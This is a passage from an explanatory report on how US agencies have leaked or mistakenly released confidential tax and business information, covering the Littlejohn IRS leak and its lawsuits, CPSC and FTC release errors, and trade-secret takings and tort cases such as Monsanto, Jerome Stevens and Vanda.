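In January 2024 Reyes sentenced him to five years in prison, more than three times the top of the guideline range, followed by three years of supervised release with 300 hours of community service. She also fined him $5,000, the most the statute allowed. The New York Times called the prison term one of the longest in a federal leak investigation (via TaxProf Blog, 2024). Cheng Yi Liang, the FDA chemist, also received five years, but that was within his guideline range.

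Reyes gave several reasons for going so far above the range. Littlejohn had targeted a sitting president, which she called "an attack on our constitutional democracy". He had planned the thefts over several years, had sought the job in order to commit them, and had received regular training on protecting taxpayers' data as part of the IRS work. Thousands of victims also faced the possibility that ProPublica would publish more of their information. Reyes wanted to deter other officials and contractors, though she did not think a long sentence was needed to stop Littlejohn from offending again.

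Littlejohn appealed, arguing that Reyes had decided on the sentence in advance and misjudged his motives, and that a letter from 25 members of Congress urging the maximum had influenced her. On 17 July 2026 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the sentence. They thought Reyes's private communications with the lawyers should have been on the record, but saw no sign that she had decided in advance. Reyes had said that the letter would not affect her decision.

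Littlejohn's lawyers also cited 27 other cases, almost all with shorter prison sentences. Only nine involved section 7213, and the court found that most, if not all, concerned fewer records and fewer victims. None involved a sitting president's taxes. He is due for release on 8 August 2027, according to the Free Beacon's *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info*.

### Did he act in the public interest?

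Littlejohn said voters should be able to see the president's tax returns before they voted, and that taxpayers deserved to know how easily the wealthiest avoided tax. The articles reported that Trump and some of the richest Americans had paid little or no federal tax for years. Even Reyes accepted that Littlejohn had acted from "a genuine belief of doing the right thing". Because he pleaded guilty, his motives could affect only the length of his sentence.

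The leaker's critics argue that the harm outweighed any benefit. Victims told the court about lost business, damaged reputations and threats to their families. Reason's *Stealing Innocent People's Tax Returns Isn't Heroic* (2025), an opinion article, adds that people report their income more willingly when they trust the IRS to keep it secret.

The public-interest argument is much stronger for leaking Trump's returns than for leaking the rest. Voters had an obvious interest in a president's finances, and it is debatable whether informing them is an attack on democracy. The appeals court answered that Littlejohn had tried to influence an election by illegal means. He also gave ProPublica the records of about 8,200 people and entities, and its articles used data on at least 152 of them, or roughly 2%. Most of the others lost their privacy without the public learning anything from their records.

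Littlejohn's five-year sentence, the maximum, is still severe for someone with no criminal record who pleaded guilty and cooperated. Other leakers may see little reason to confess if a guilty plea doesn't shorten the sentence. But prosecutors had charged him with only one count, a decision the appeals court called lenient.

### Whom can the taxpayers sue?

Section 7431 gives taxpayers $1,000 for each unauthorised inspection or disclosure of their tax information, or more if they can prove greater losses. They need to show only negligence. They must sue within two years of discovering the disclosure. A company whose secret formula leaks has no comparable right under the Trade Secrets Act.

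Taxpayers can sue the United States if a federal officer or employee disclosed their information, but otherwise they must sue the person who disclosed it. Littlejohn worked inside the IRS's systems but was employed by Booz Allen, so the two sides could argue over whether he counted as a federal employee.

Kenneth Griffin, the billionaire founder of the hedge fund Citadel, sued the IRS in 2022. In a brief in *Griffin v. IRS* (2023), the government argued that Littlejohn was not an IRS employee and that Griffin's claim was therefore against Littlejohn. According to a later order in *Griffin v. Internal Revenue Service*, Griffin replied that Littlejohn counted as a federal employee. He also made two claims that did not depend on Littlejohn's status: that IRS employees had unlawfully given Littlejohn access to the records, and that they had failed to protect the data.

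The court dismissed a separate claim under the Privacy Act but let the case continue under section 7431. Griffin withdrew the case in June 2024, after a year and a half, in return for a public apology but no money. The IRS (2024) acknowledged that it had "failed to prevent" Littlejohn's crime and said it had strengthened its data security. The apology was probably worth more than $1,000 to someone of Griffin's wealth. The settlement left Littlejohn's status undecided.

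Warren, the pipeline executive, sued the contractor, Booz Allen, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Maryland allowed the claim to proceed. The judge said that Warren's success would largely depend on showing that Littlejohn had disclosed the records within the scope of his employment. This may be hard to prove, because Littlejohn has admitted seeking the job to steal records for his own purposes. Booz Allen also argued that Warren had sued too late, since ProPublica published its article about him in December 2021 and he filed in April 2024. Warren replied that he did not know who was responsible until the criminal charges, and the judge left the issue open.

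In March 2026 a judge dismissed Senator Rick Scott's suit because Scott had not properly stated where Littlejohn lived before prison, which the court needed to know to establish its jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sen. Rick Scott’s Tax Leak Suit Stalls Over Littlejohn Domicile* (2026).

### The $2.5 million payment to five plaintiffs

*Safe Harbor International LLC v. Booz Allen Hamilton* is a proposed class action filed in 2025 against Booz Allen, the IRS and the Treasury. The government again argued that it was not liable for a contractor's conduct. On 2 April 2026, Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Booz Allen, IRS Can’t Escape Class Suit Over Littlejohn Leaks* (2026).

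In August the Justice Department offered the five named plaintiffs $500,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. ProPublica, which had received the leaked records, reported the payments in November. The plaintiffs had alleged two disclosures each, which would have entitled them to $2,000 each under the statute. The department offered each plaintiff 250 times that amount before they had to prove any losses.

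Two political appointees signed the offer instead of the career lawyer handling the case. ProPublica also reported that nobody had consulted the IRS's lawyers about the terms, and that IRS employees objected that no evidence supported the amount. One plaintiff was a golf professional at a Trump club. An investor in another plaintiff led a firm that had put $100 million into Trump's media company. The investor's spokesperson said the investor had not known about the lawsuit, and the Trump Organization said it had no involvement. A White House spokesperson said the Justice Department was resolving cases efficiently "to avoid extraordinary liability".

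Two more people have asked to continue the case on behalf of the class, so the payment did not end it. If 10,000 taxpayers each received $500,000, the total would be $5 billion. At the statutory rate of $1,000 per disclosure, one disclosure for each of the roughly 406,000 affected taxpayers would cost $406 million. The government might owe much less if courts accept its argument about contractors or find that many taxpayers sued too late.

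### The president's $10 billion lawsuit

In January 2026, Trump, two of his sons and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for $10 billion. Legal experts thought the case was weak because the leaker was a contractor and the time limit for suing might have passed, according to KIOS's *Judge dismisses Trump's IRS lawsuit, paving the way for a settlement* (2026).

The Justice Department announced a settlement in May. The plaintiffs would receive an apology but no money, and the government would create a $1.776 billion fund for people who claimed to be victims of "weaponization and lawfare" (CBS News, *Trump settles $10 billion lawsuit against IRS over tax returns*). A separate order barred the IRS from investigating Trump, his family and his businesses. The administration abandoned the fund after objections in Congress.

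On 13 July Judge Kathleen Williams ruled that there had never been a genuine dispute, because Trump controlled the agencies he was suing. Rainey (2026) reports in *Judge Blasts Trump's 'Improper' $10 Billion Lawsuit Against IRS* that she found no connection between the size of the fund and any specific harm. She held that she had no jurisdiction over the order on IRS investigations, but barred Trump and his family from calling the agreement a "settlement" in official proceedings. Litman writes in *Return of the Living Slush Fund*, a commentary critical of the administration, that her ruling was still under appeal in November 2026.

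Neither the $10 billion nor the $1.776 billion is a usable estimate of a leak's cost. The plaintiffs did not explain how they arrived at the $10 billion, and no opponent with separate interests tested it. The $1.776 billion fund would have compensated other people for grievances unrelated to the leaked returns. The Safe Harbor payments are also a poor guide, since the plaintiffs never had to prove what the leak cost them.

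### What happened to Booz Allen's contracts

On 26 January 2026, two years after Littlejohn's sentencing, the Treasury cancelled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen. The contracts were worth $4.8 million a year and $21 million in total, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the firm had failed to protect confidential taxpayer data.

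Booz Allen's shares fell by as much as 12.6% that day (Bloomberg Law, *US Treasury Says It’s Canceled Booz Allen Hamilton Contracts*, 2026). Investors may have feared that other departments would also cancel contracts. Two days later, the Pentagon said it had $8.8 billion in active contracts with Booz Allen, more than 400 times the value of the cancelled ones (Bloomberg Law, *Booz’s Pentagon Contracts Still Active After Treasury Squeeze*, 2026). The direct loss was therefore small for a company of Booz Allen's size, although the company also had to defend itself in court.

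Booz Allen presented itself as a victim of the leak. In July 2025 it urged the appeals court to uphold Littlejohn's sentence, arguing that his crime had damaged its reputation and exposed it to "baseless lawsuits", according to Law360's *USA v. Charles Littlejohn*. Littlejohn objected that his former employer's opinion was irrelevant.

### What the IRS changed

The government blamed Booz Allen when it cancelled the contracts, but prosecutors described the download controls that Littlejohn evaded as the IRS's own. Fortune (2024) reported that the GAO and the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration had warned for years that such a breach was possible.

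In its apology to Griffin, the IRS said it had made "substantial investments" in data security to address weaknesses the inspector general had identified. It also promised to keep working with outside auditors and reporting to Congress. The apology does not describe any specific control, such as a block on uploads to private websites or closer checks on broad database searches.

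## How do agencies release trade secrets by mistake?

Agency staff have mistakenly released companies' confidential information while answering requests for data or filing papers in court. In these cases, the agency had no control to prevent the release or its staff used the control wrongly, whereas Littlejohn had to get around the IRS's controls to take tax records.

### The steps before a release

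When someone asks for records that may contain CBI, a careful agency does roughly the following:

1. It finds the records that match the request.
2. It identifies anything in them that the law protects.
3. It tells the company that supplied the information and gives it time to object.
4. It decides what to withhold.
5. It removes that material from the copy that will leave the agency.
6. A second person checks the copy.
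7. It sends the copy to the right recipient.

A planned publication or court filing goes through most of the same steps, although nobody has requested the document.

The EPA first denies any FOIA request for information that may be confidential, then contacts the company, which has 15 working days to justify its claim of confidentiality. If the company does so, the agency's lawyers make the final decision. If the company waives the claim, the EPA releases the information. Denying the request first helps prevent accidental releases, because an official who forgets about the file only delays a release.

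Disclosure can take months. On 8 April 1991 campaigners asked the EPA for the confidential formula statements of six pesticides, mainly to learn their inert ingredients (everything except the active substance). The EPA denied the request in May, and the campaigners appealed in July. In December the agency released partial copies for three of the pesticides, with almost all the inert ingredients blocked out, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1996).

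The campaigners sued, and in 1996 a court examined the EPA's reasons for withholding information about each product, including Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. For another product, Aatrex 80W, the court found that the EPA had not shown that disclosure would harm the manufacturer's competitive position, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Browner*. Reviewers can therefore withhold too much as well as too little.

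Releasing too much is particularly harmful when the requester is a competitor. *Protecting Business Secrets Under the Freedom of Information Act* (Stevenson, 1982) described a dramatic rise in businesses' use of FOIA to get information that other businesses had submitted to agencies. Some firms specialised in making such requests.

### Redactions that anyone could undo

In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, was trying to stop Whole Foods Market from buying Wild Oats, a rival natural-food chain. Whole Foods said the court had twice ordered its confidential information kept under seal (Law360, 2007).

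On 14 August the FTC's lawyers electronically filed a document in which they had shaded the sensitive words black but had not removed them. Anyone who downloaded the file could search for the words or copy and paste them, according to The Wall Street Journal (2007). The lawyers would have found the error before filing if they had copied one blacked-out passage into a blank document.

The document stated that opening a Whole Foods store could cut revenue at nearby Wild Oats stores by 30% or more, according to Associated Press' *FTC's Whole Foods Case Revealed* (2007). Los Angeles Times' *Court files reveal Whole Foods plans* reported that the document also discussed Whole Foods' closely held marketing strategies. The document suggested that Whole Foods would close 30 or more Wild Oats stores after the merger. Whole Foods replied that it could not make final decisions about stores until the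 deal was complete. It also claimed that the filing had exposed trade secrets belonging to Wild Oats and third parties, according to Progressive Grocer's *Whole Foods Probes FTC Leak of Proprietary Information*.

By the next day, court officials had replaced the document with scanned images of its pages, which had no text behind the black. The Daily Herald compared this method to covering parts of a page with black paper before photocopying it. But the Associated Press had already downloaded the original and reported its contents. The FTC declined to comment and apparently announced no discipline.

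### Product-safety data sent without review

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects reports of injuries and deaths linked to household products and answers requests for the data through its Clearinghouse. Section 6(b) of its governing statute restricts what it can release about a named manufacturer. The agency must first take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that disclosure is fair, and must normally give the company more than 15 days' notice.

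On 1 April 2019 Consumer Reports, which tests products, told the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) that it had received manufacturers' data that the agency should have removed. The CPSC soon found that it had sent restricted data to others too. By its first count, the releases included data on about 10,900 manufacturers and the street addresses, ages and genders of about 30,000 consumers. Most of the data had gone to Consumer Reports and a researcher at Texas A&M University, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CPSC Section 6(b) Data Handling* (2019).

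Much of this information came from hospitals, death certificates and the public instead of from manufacturers, so it was not CBI in the strict sense. Nancy Cowles, who directed the consumer group Kids In Danger, said it "would be public in any other agency", according to ISHN's *Safety agency probes data breach amid complaints about muzzling of hazard information*. The case is still the best-documented example of an agency releasing restricted business information by mistake, because the agency's inspector general reconstructed how it happened.

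The CPSC's FOIA office removed restricted material from responses to formal FOIA requests, but many requests bypassed that review. When someone phoned or emailed instead, the data staff removed the material themselves, according to the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020). They had no written rules on what to remove, and no policy required a supervisor to check their work.

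The software made errors more likely. The agency's older search tool removed restricted data by default, but it was slow, often crashed and could search only two product categories at a time. A replacement introduced in 2010 could search any number of categories, but it left the restricted data in. Staff then had to delete those data by hand from reports that could have thousands of rows, and the data were not always in the same column.

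One analyst described sending out a spreadsheet on fire pits in October 2018. The analyst had asked someone else to check it first, but both missed the manufacturer and model names. A second reader is therefore a weak safeguard when neither person is trained and the file is long.

In June 2019 the acting chairman, Ann Marie Buerkle, told senators that staff routinely received training on section 6(b) and that senior staff and lawyers reviewed documents before release. Front-line employees told the Senate Commerce Committee that they had received no formal training and knew of no such review. In 2015 the inspector general had warned the agency that the Clearinghouse lacked written procedures and supervisory review.

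### Why the counts differ

The CPSC assigned managers responsible for the Clearinghouse to measure the breach. They began with a spreadsheet that was supposed to list every request and found 29 recipients. Next, they checked a mailbox where staff were supposed to copy their replies and found four more. Finally, they sampled about 5,000 of 14,022 emails and found another three.

The inspector general distrusted this work and hired an accounting firm to examine all 16,700 emails with attachments that Clearinghouse staff had sent outside the agency since 2010. The firm used an AI tool and had people check a sample of the tool's results.

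| Source | Period | Recipients | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce Committee, using the agency's first count | December 2017 to March 2019 | 29 | Improper releases the agency had identified |
| CPSC's final search | 2017 to 2019 | 36 | Large releases of manufacturers' data |
| CPSC Office of Inspector General | January 2010 to June 2019 | 556 | Any emailed attachment with restricted business or personal data that broke the rules, including unencrypted ones |

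The 556 recipients received 1,725 emails. Most of the violations involved sending protected data without encryption, which the agency had not tried to count, so it did not necessarily miss 520 releases like the one to Consumer Reports. Some recipients of the unencrypted data may have been entitled to it, since a manufacturer can obtain detailed reports about its own products. The CPSC's management made a similar objection and added that it had not received copies of the emails.

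Managers had blamed staff turnover and a new tracking method for the releases of 2017 to 2019, but the inspector general's dates show that about three-quarters of the emails were sent before the tracking spreadsheet came into use in October 2016. The full total is probably higher, because the agency kept no record of what the Clearinghouse had sent by fax or on CDs, and the count left out roughly 2,800 emails about the agency's public complaints website.

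### What the CPSC could get back

On 5 April 2019 the agency asked the recipients it had identified to return or destroy the information. By the end of July, all of them had reportedly agreed except Consumer Reports, which destroyed the personal data but kept the data on manufacturers. The agency could not recall anything from recipients it had not yet found, and it had to rely on the others' assurances that no copies remained.

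Consumer Reports kept the data because they included deaths linked to the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, a sloping sleeper for babies. Its own investigation connected the product to at least 32 infant deaths. *CR statement regarding CPSC information disclosure* says that a CPSC official asked Consumer Reports not to publish the story and that it refused in the interest of safety. The agency and Fisher-Price issued a warning on 5 April, Consumer Reports published on 8 April, and Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock 'n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths* (2019).

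The timing suggests that the mistake, and the refusal to correct it, brought the recall forward. But the CPSC could have tried to warn parents by publishing the sleeper data deliberately, and defended that decision, because Section 6(b) permits a shorter notice period when public health and safety require it. The accidental release gave the manufacturer no chance to object and left an outside organisation to decide what the public should know.

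Agencies can also make some of these releases official policy. After the breach, the CPSC published a Clearinghouse data set online, which should leave staff with fewer requests to answer by hand. The EPA gives companies' pesticide studies to people who sign an "Affirmation of Non-multinational Status". This is meant to keep the studies from large competitors, but it works only if requesters tell the truth.

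### What happened to the staff

Two senior CPSC officials raised concerns with the Senate committee about the agency's handling of the breach, and one suspected that the releases were deliberate. In late May 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 against asking the FBI or the Justice Department for an independent investigation. The committee's staff and the inspector general both later concluded that incompetence and mismanagement caused the breach. The inspector general found no evidence of collusion with Consumer Reports.

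The CPSC considered the breach in four employees' performance appraisals. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider disciplining supervisors who had signed annual statements that the Clearinghouse's controls worked. Several of them admitted they had known about problems for years. One statement dated from September 2019, five months after the agency discovered the breach, and the CPSC later retracted it.

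The inspector general's current list of open recommendations does not include the one on discipline, according to the status page for the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach*. The agency has presumably carried out the review, but it may not have punished anyone, because the recommendation asked it only to "consider" discipline.

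The agency also stopped sending data directly from the Clearinghouse and routed requests through the FOIA office, which checks them in two steps, according to CPSC's *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure*. Staff went back to the older search tool because it left out restricted data by default. In September 2020 the inspector general noted that the agency's lawyers were still reviewing releases but had not reviewed some responses to groups writing voluntary safety standards.

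### The complaint that closed a research programme

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, including futures, holds detailed trading data. It used to bring academics into its chief economist's office to study the data. These outsiders had access before anyone planned a publication, so the agency had to control both who could see the data and what they could later put in a paper.

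CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges, complained to the CFTC in a December letter, apparently from 2012, that the agency was sharing sensitive market information with outside researchers. Reuters obtained the letter through a FOIA request. The complaint appears to have led the CFTC to close its research programme, according to GlobalCapital's *CME Prompts CFTC To Close Research Program*. The CFTC's list of released records describes an internal investigation into how the agency brought in outside researchers, prompted by a complaint about an outside research paper.

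In response, the CFTC ended long-term research, barred publication of finished work and cut two-thirds of the economists affiliated with the office, according to the inspector general's summary, which Zwirb quotes in *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress*. Themis Trading, a broker that writes critically about high-speed trading, reported that the number of economists fell from 39 in December 2012 to 11 in January 2014. A professor told the firm anonymously that similar research had also stalled at the SEC.

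The complaint from CME, an exchange operator, does not prove that any trader's positions became public, and CME had a commercial interest in how researchers used the data. The agency may have had good reason to suspend access while it checked. Blocking finished papers is harder to justify, since reviewers could have examined each one for details that identified traders. According to GlobalCapital's *CFTC research quashed for political ends, finds inspector general*, the office was later accused of blocking studies on politically inconvenient topics. If the accusation is right, concern about secrecy may have made it easier to suppress research for other reasons.

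The office also faced allegations that its economists had misused confidential information. The CFTC Office of the Inspector General (2017) reported that it had opened a preliminary investigation into the allegations. The CFTC now works with academics again, under rules on confidentiality and publication that its *Collaboration with Researchers* describes as strict.

### Why errors rarely lead to charges

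The Trade Secrets Act does not cover mistakes like these, because the court in *Wallington* limited it to knowing disclosures. The CPSC analysts said they did not know the rule, and the FTC's lawyers evidently thought they had hidden the text. Littlejohn, by contrast, went to prison for a leak he had planned.

The CPSC supervisors are a harder case because some knew the controls were poor and still vouched for them. The Trade Secrets Act would still be difficult to apply, because they knew about weak controls and not about a particular disclosure. Prosecutors convicted Liang, the FDA chemist, of making false statements on a disclosure form, but they apparently brought no such charge over the CPSC's statements. They would have had to prove that the signers were lying and not merely careless. The inspector general called the officials "grossly negligent at best" and did not determine whether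 they had lied.

Companies have few remedies after a mistaken release, when it is too late for a reverse-FOIA suit. After the CPSC's release, manufacturers could ask the agency to retract inaccurate information but could not enforce section 6(b), according to a commentary in The National Law Review. The drug maker Jerome Stevens sought money from the government after the FDA posted the company's trade secrets online.

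## When must the government pay for disclosing a trade secret?

A company that loses a trade secret through a US agency can seek money from the government in two main ways. It can bring a takings claim, arguing that the government took its private property and owes it just compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. It can also bring a tort claim, a civil claim for a wrongful act such as misusing a trade secret. Takings claims suit disclosures that an agency makes as part of its official work, and tort claims suit those that the law forbids, though the two can overlap. In the leading cases, courts have mostly decided whether a company may claim at all, not how much it should receive.

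### What Monsanto gave the EPA

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it filed with the EPA to register its pesticides. The company also used these data to develop new products and find new uses for old ones. Competitors would have found the data valuable too, so Monsanto kept them under strict security. Developing a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years, and Monsanto brought to market only about one in every 10,000 chemicals it tested.

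The dispute began when Congress amended the pesticide law in 1978 and gave the EPA two new powers over such data.

The EPA could use one company's data to judge a competitor's application, which saved the competitor from repeating the research. The original company had ten years of exclusive use of data on a new active ingredient. Competitors could rely on other data filed after 1969, but for the first 15 years after filing they had to offer to pay. If the companies could not agree on a price, an arbitrator set it, and courts could review the award only for fraud or similar misconduct. Once these periods ended, competitors could rely on the data without paying.

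The EPA could also disclose health and safety studies to the public, even if this revealed trade secrets. It could not give the studies to multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent, and it could reveal manufacturing processes only to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The law provided no payment for these disclosures.

Monsanto sued. A federal trial court in Missouri held that the amendments gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense," and it permanently barred the EPA from applying them. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, appealed to the Supreme Court.

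### Why a trade secret can be property

The Fifth Amendment protects property without defining it, so courts look to other sources, especially state law. Monsanto had its headquarters in Missouri, where courts treated trade secrets as property. The EPA accepted that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to trade secrets. The U.S. Supreme Court added that trade secrets share features with other property. An owner can sell one or place it in a trust, and if the owner goes bankrupt, it passes to the bankruptcy trustee.

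The EPA argued that federal pesticide law overrode whatever rights Missouri had created. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress avoid paying for any property by passing a law that overrode the owner's rights.

An owner can lose a trade secret by revealing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, so disclosing Monsanto's data could be a taking even though Monsanto could still use the data itself. The Court also held that lost sales cannot be the taking of a trade secret if they result from customers valuing the product less, rather than from a competitor learning how to copy it. This would be the case if a published study revealed that a pesticide had harmful side effects and farmers stopped buying it.

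### Why the filing date mattered

To decide whether an interference with property is a taking, courts usually consider the economic impact of the government's action, its character, and whether it upset a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", meaning something the owner could reasonably count on when it invested. In Monsanto's case, the U.S. Supreme Court found the company's expectations decisive, and those expectations depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data.

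Suppose Monsanto had filed three similar secret safety studies, in 1971, 1975 and 1979, and the EPA had published all of them in 1985:

- **The 1971 study.** No payment is due. At that time the pesticide law did not address the disclosure of safety data. The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee companies confidentiality. In a heavily regulated industry that worried the public, Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might later decide to publish.
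- **The 1975 study.** Payment may be due. Amendments that took effect in October 1972 let companies mark data as trade secrets, and barred the EPA from publishing those secrets or using them for other applicants without consent. Monsanto could reasonably rely on this explicit promise.
- **The 1979 study.** No payment is due. By then, the 1978 amendments had warned companies that the EPA could publish safety data. Monsanto chose to file in return for permission to sell its product. If it valued secrecy more, it could sell the pesticide only in other countries.

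Even for the 1975 study, Monsanto would have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them as such when filing, and that the disclosure broke the promise. If the EPA had instead used the study to approve a competitor's product, Monsanto could claim only for losses that arbitration had not covered.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about public disclosure of the oldest data. She pointed out that the Trade Secrets Act had already forbidden such disclosures, and that the trial court had found that the government's policy until 1970 was to keep the data confidential. She thought a general criminal law should give companies at least as much assurance as a confidentiality clause in the pesticide law. She noted that the industry was no less regulated after 1972, so regulation could not explain why it was reasonable to expect confidentiality in 1975 but not in 1971.

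O'Connor's argument is persuasive on public disclosure. The EPA conceded that the Agriculture Department, which ran the programme until 1970, had not published safety data in practice. O'Connor was less sure about the government's use of old data to judge competitors' applications, and would have sent that question back to the trial court. An industry association had told Congress in 1972 that officials already used data this way, which makes the majority's view more plausible on that point.

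### Why the company gets money and not an injunction

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have blocked the EPA. The Constitution does not require the government to pay before it takes property, provided the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. Monsanto could do so under the Tucker Act, which allows certain claims for money against the United States, including constitutional claims. If a competitor had relied on its data, Monsanto would first have to go through arbitration. The pesticide law offered no compensation for public disclosure, so Monsanto could seek it only under the Tucker Act.

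A taking must also be for public use. The trial court thought using Monsanto's data to help competitors was a private use. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress wanted to avoid duplicated research and make it easier for new firms to compete. Publishing the data would also let people check the EPA's decisions and judge for themselves the risks of using a product.

The pesticide law authorised the EPA's disclosures, so Monsanto, unlike Chrysler in its 1979 case, could not block them as unlawful. A company in Monsanto's position must accept the disclosure and then prove what the secret was worth.

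The Supreme Court's ruling gave Monsanto no money. Several competitors had offered to pay for using its data, but no arbitration had taken place, and the trial court had not found that the EPA had used the data for anyone else's application. The Court sent the case back, leaving Monsanto with a possible claim for secrets filed during a period of just under six years.

### The thyroid drug process on the FDA's website

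Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company, made Unithroid, a levothyroxine tablet for thyroid disease. Doctors had prescribed levothyroxine since the 1950s, but in 1997 the FDA concluded that no tablet on the market had been shown to be stable and consistent in strength, and told manufacturers to get approval by August 2000. The company applied in October 1999. Its application described the order in which it combined the ingredients, the steps that followed and how it processed the active substance, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005).

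On 21 August 2000 the FDA approved Unithroid, the first levothyroxine tablet to meet the new requirements. The next day, the agency posted Jerome Stevens's manufacturing information on its website. The company discovered this about four months later and demanded that the FDA remove it. The agency took down some of the information on 12 January 2001 and the rest on 23 January, after further calls from the company. Competitors could have read it for five months.

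In March 2002 the company announced a claim for $1.3 billion. Pink Sheet's *Generic Unithroid approval* (2002) compared that amount with the FDA's annual operating budget of $1.7 billion. The company sued that October.

The company also complained that it was harmed by the FDA's two extensions of the deadline, which let competitors keep selling unapproved tablets for up to three years after Unithroid's approval. Expecting to gain customers when those tablets left the market, the company had doubled its staff and spent $2 million on expansion. It said that after the extensions it had to lay off half its workforce, and that surplus Unithroid worth up to $30 million had to be destroyed.

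### Can a company sue over a mistaken disclosure?

The US government can be sued only if it consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims over wrongful acts that federal employees commit in the course of their work, but it excludes claims over discretionary decisions, meaning those that involve judgement about public policy. It also excludes claims over certain intentional wrongs, including interference with contract rights.

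The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2004). The trial judge explained that the $1.3 billion estimate assumed Jerome Stevens and one other approved manufacturer would have split 90% of the market. That could have happened only if the FDA had kept to its deadline. The judge concluded that the extensions of that deadline, not the disclosure, had caused the company's losses. Granting them was a discretionary decision, so the government was immune.

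In April 2005 the D.C. Circuit revived the two tort claims, for misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of confidence. Both sides appeared to accept that the FDA had no discretion to publish trade secrets, because federal laws forbade it. The company had alleged that the disclosure itself caused harm, and at that early stage the court had to treat the allegation as true. Neither tort is on the Act's list of excluded intentional wrongs, so it did not matter whether the FDA had posted the information deliberately or by accident.

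The court relied partly on *Kramer v. U.S. Department of the Army*, a 1980 case about a manufacturer of mortar projectiles. The Army had allegedly learned in confidence who her exclusive supplier was, told a competitor, and then given the competitor her contract. The Second Circuit let her sue for misappropriation of a trade secret.

The D.C. Circuit decided only that Jerome Stevens could pursue its claims, and it is unclear how the case ended. At a trial, the company would have had to separate the harm caused by the disclosure from that caused by the extended deadlines. The FDA said it had checked competitors' applications and found that none had used the company's information. The appeals court considered this irrelevant to whether the case could proceed, but it would have been strong evidence on damages. The $1.3 billion figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the leak cost. Unlike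 a taxpayer whose return leaks, a company whose manufacturing process leaks has no right to a fixed minimum payment and must prove its loss.

The company had also claimed that the disclosure violated its right to due process, but it asked only for a declaration that the FDA had acted wrongly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed those claims because the information was no longer online and the company had not shown any continuing harm. The complaint did not seek compensation for a taking.

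### Vanda's claim over generic copies

Vanda Pharmaceuticals made a takings claim. It makes Fanapt, for schizophrenia, and Hetlioz, for a sleep disorder. When it applied for approval of each drug, it proposed a dissolution specification, which sets how quickly the drug must dissolve. The FDA rejected both proposals and suggested alternatives, which Vanda adopted.

Four companies later applied to sell generic copies. The FDA rejected their proposed specifications and recommended the ones it had approved for Vanda. FDA reviewers' notes show that they had looked up the Fanapt specification in a report on the brand-name drug, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2024). The agency also asked both makers of generic Hetlioz about particular impurities, and asked one whether it reduced the size of the drug's particles. Vanda claimed that these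 recommendations and questions revealed its secrets.

Vanda sued in May 2023, claiming both a taking and a breach of contract. In January 2024 Judge Armando Bonilla let most of the takings claim proceed. The government had argued that only an authorised act can be a taking, and that any officials who broke the law by disclosing secrets had acted without authority. The judge replied that an official can break the law while doing an authorised job. Reviewing drug applications is the FDA's job, so an unlawful disclosure made during a review could still be a taking.

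This reasoning would probably not help a company whose file an official had sold to a competitor, because taking a bribe to copy a file is not part of reviewing drugs. The Federal Tort Claims Act might not help either, because it covers only what employees do within the scope of their employment. The manufacturers whose formulations Jan Sturm gathered for American Therapeutics might therefore have had no good claim against the government, although the official's conduct was much worse than an accidental posting.

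The judge also dismissed the claim about one of the companies, Inventia, because Vanda had sued after the six-year time limit for takings claims. The FDA approved Inventia's drug in November 2016, and its correspondence with Inventia became available to the public then, but Vanda did not request the records until March 2023. A company may therefore have to request records of its competitors' approvals promptly, even if it has no evidence of a leak.

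### When a promise of secrecy becomes a contract

Vanda argued that the FDA had made an implied contract to keep Vanda's application confidential. The company relied on *Airborne Data, Inc. v. United States* (1983). In that case, a company had sent an agency an unsolicited proposal for work that contained trade secrets and a written restriction on their use. The agency used the proposal to invite bids from other firms. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, agreed that the agency had accepted a duty of confidence and broken it. In 1985 another court reached the same conclusion about a proposal that the Air Force had published.

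Judge Bonilla rejected the comparison. A company proposing a contract is trying to make a deal with the agency, whereas a company seeking approval is doing what the law requires before it can sell its product. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that, at most, the FDA had failed to meet a legal duty of confidentiality.

These rulings leave it somewhat unclear whether the government must pay companies that volunteer secrets to a regulator without seeking a contract or an approval. A written agreement signed by an official authorized to bind the government would give such a company a much stronger claim than a confidentiality stamp on its documents.

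### Why Vanda lost in 2025

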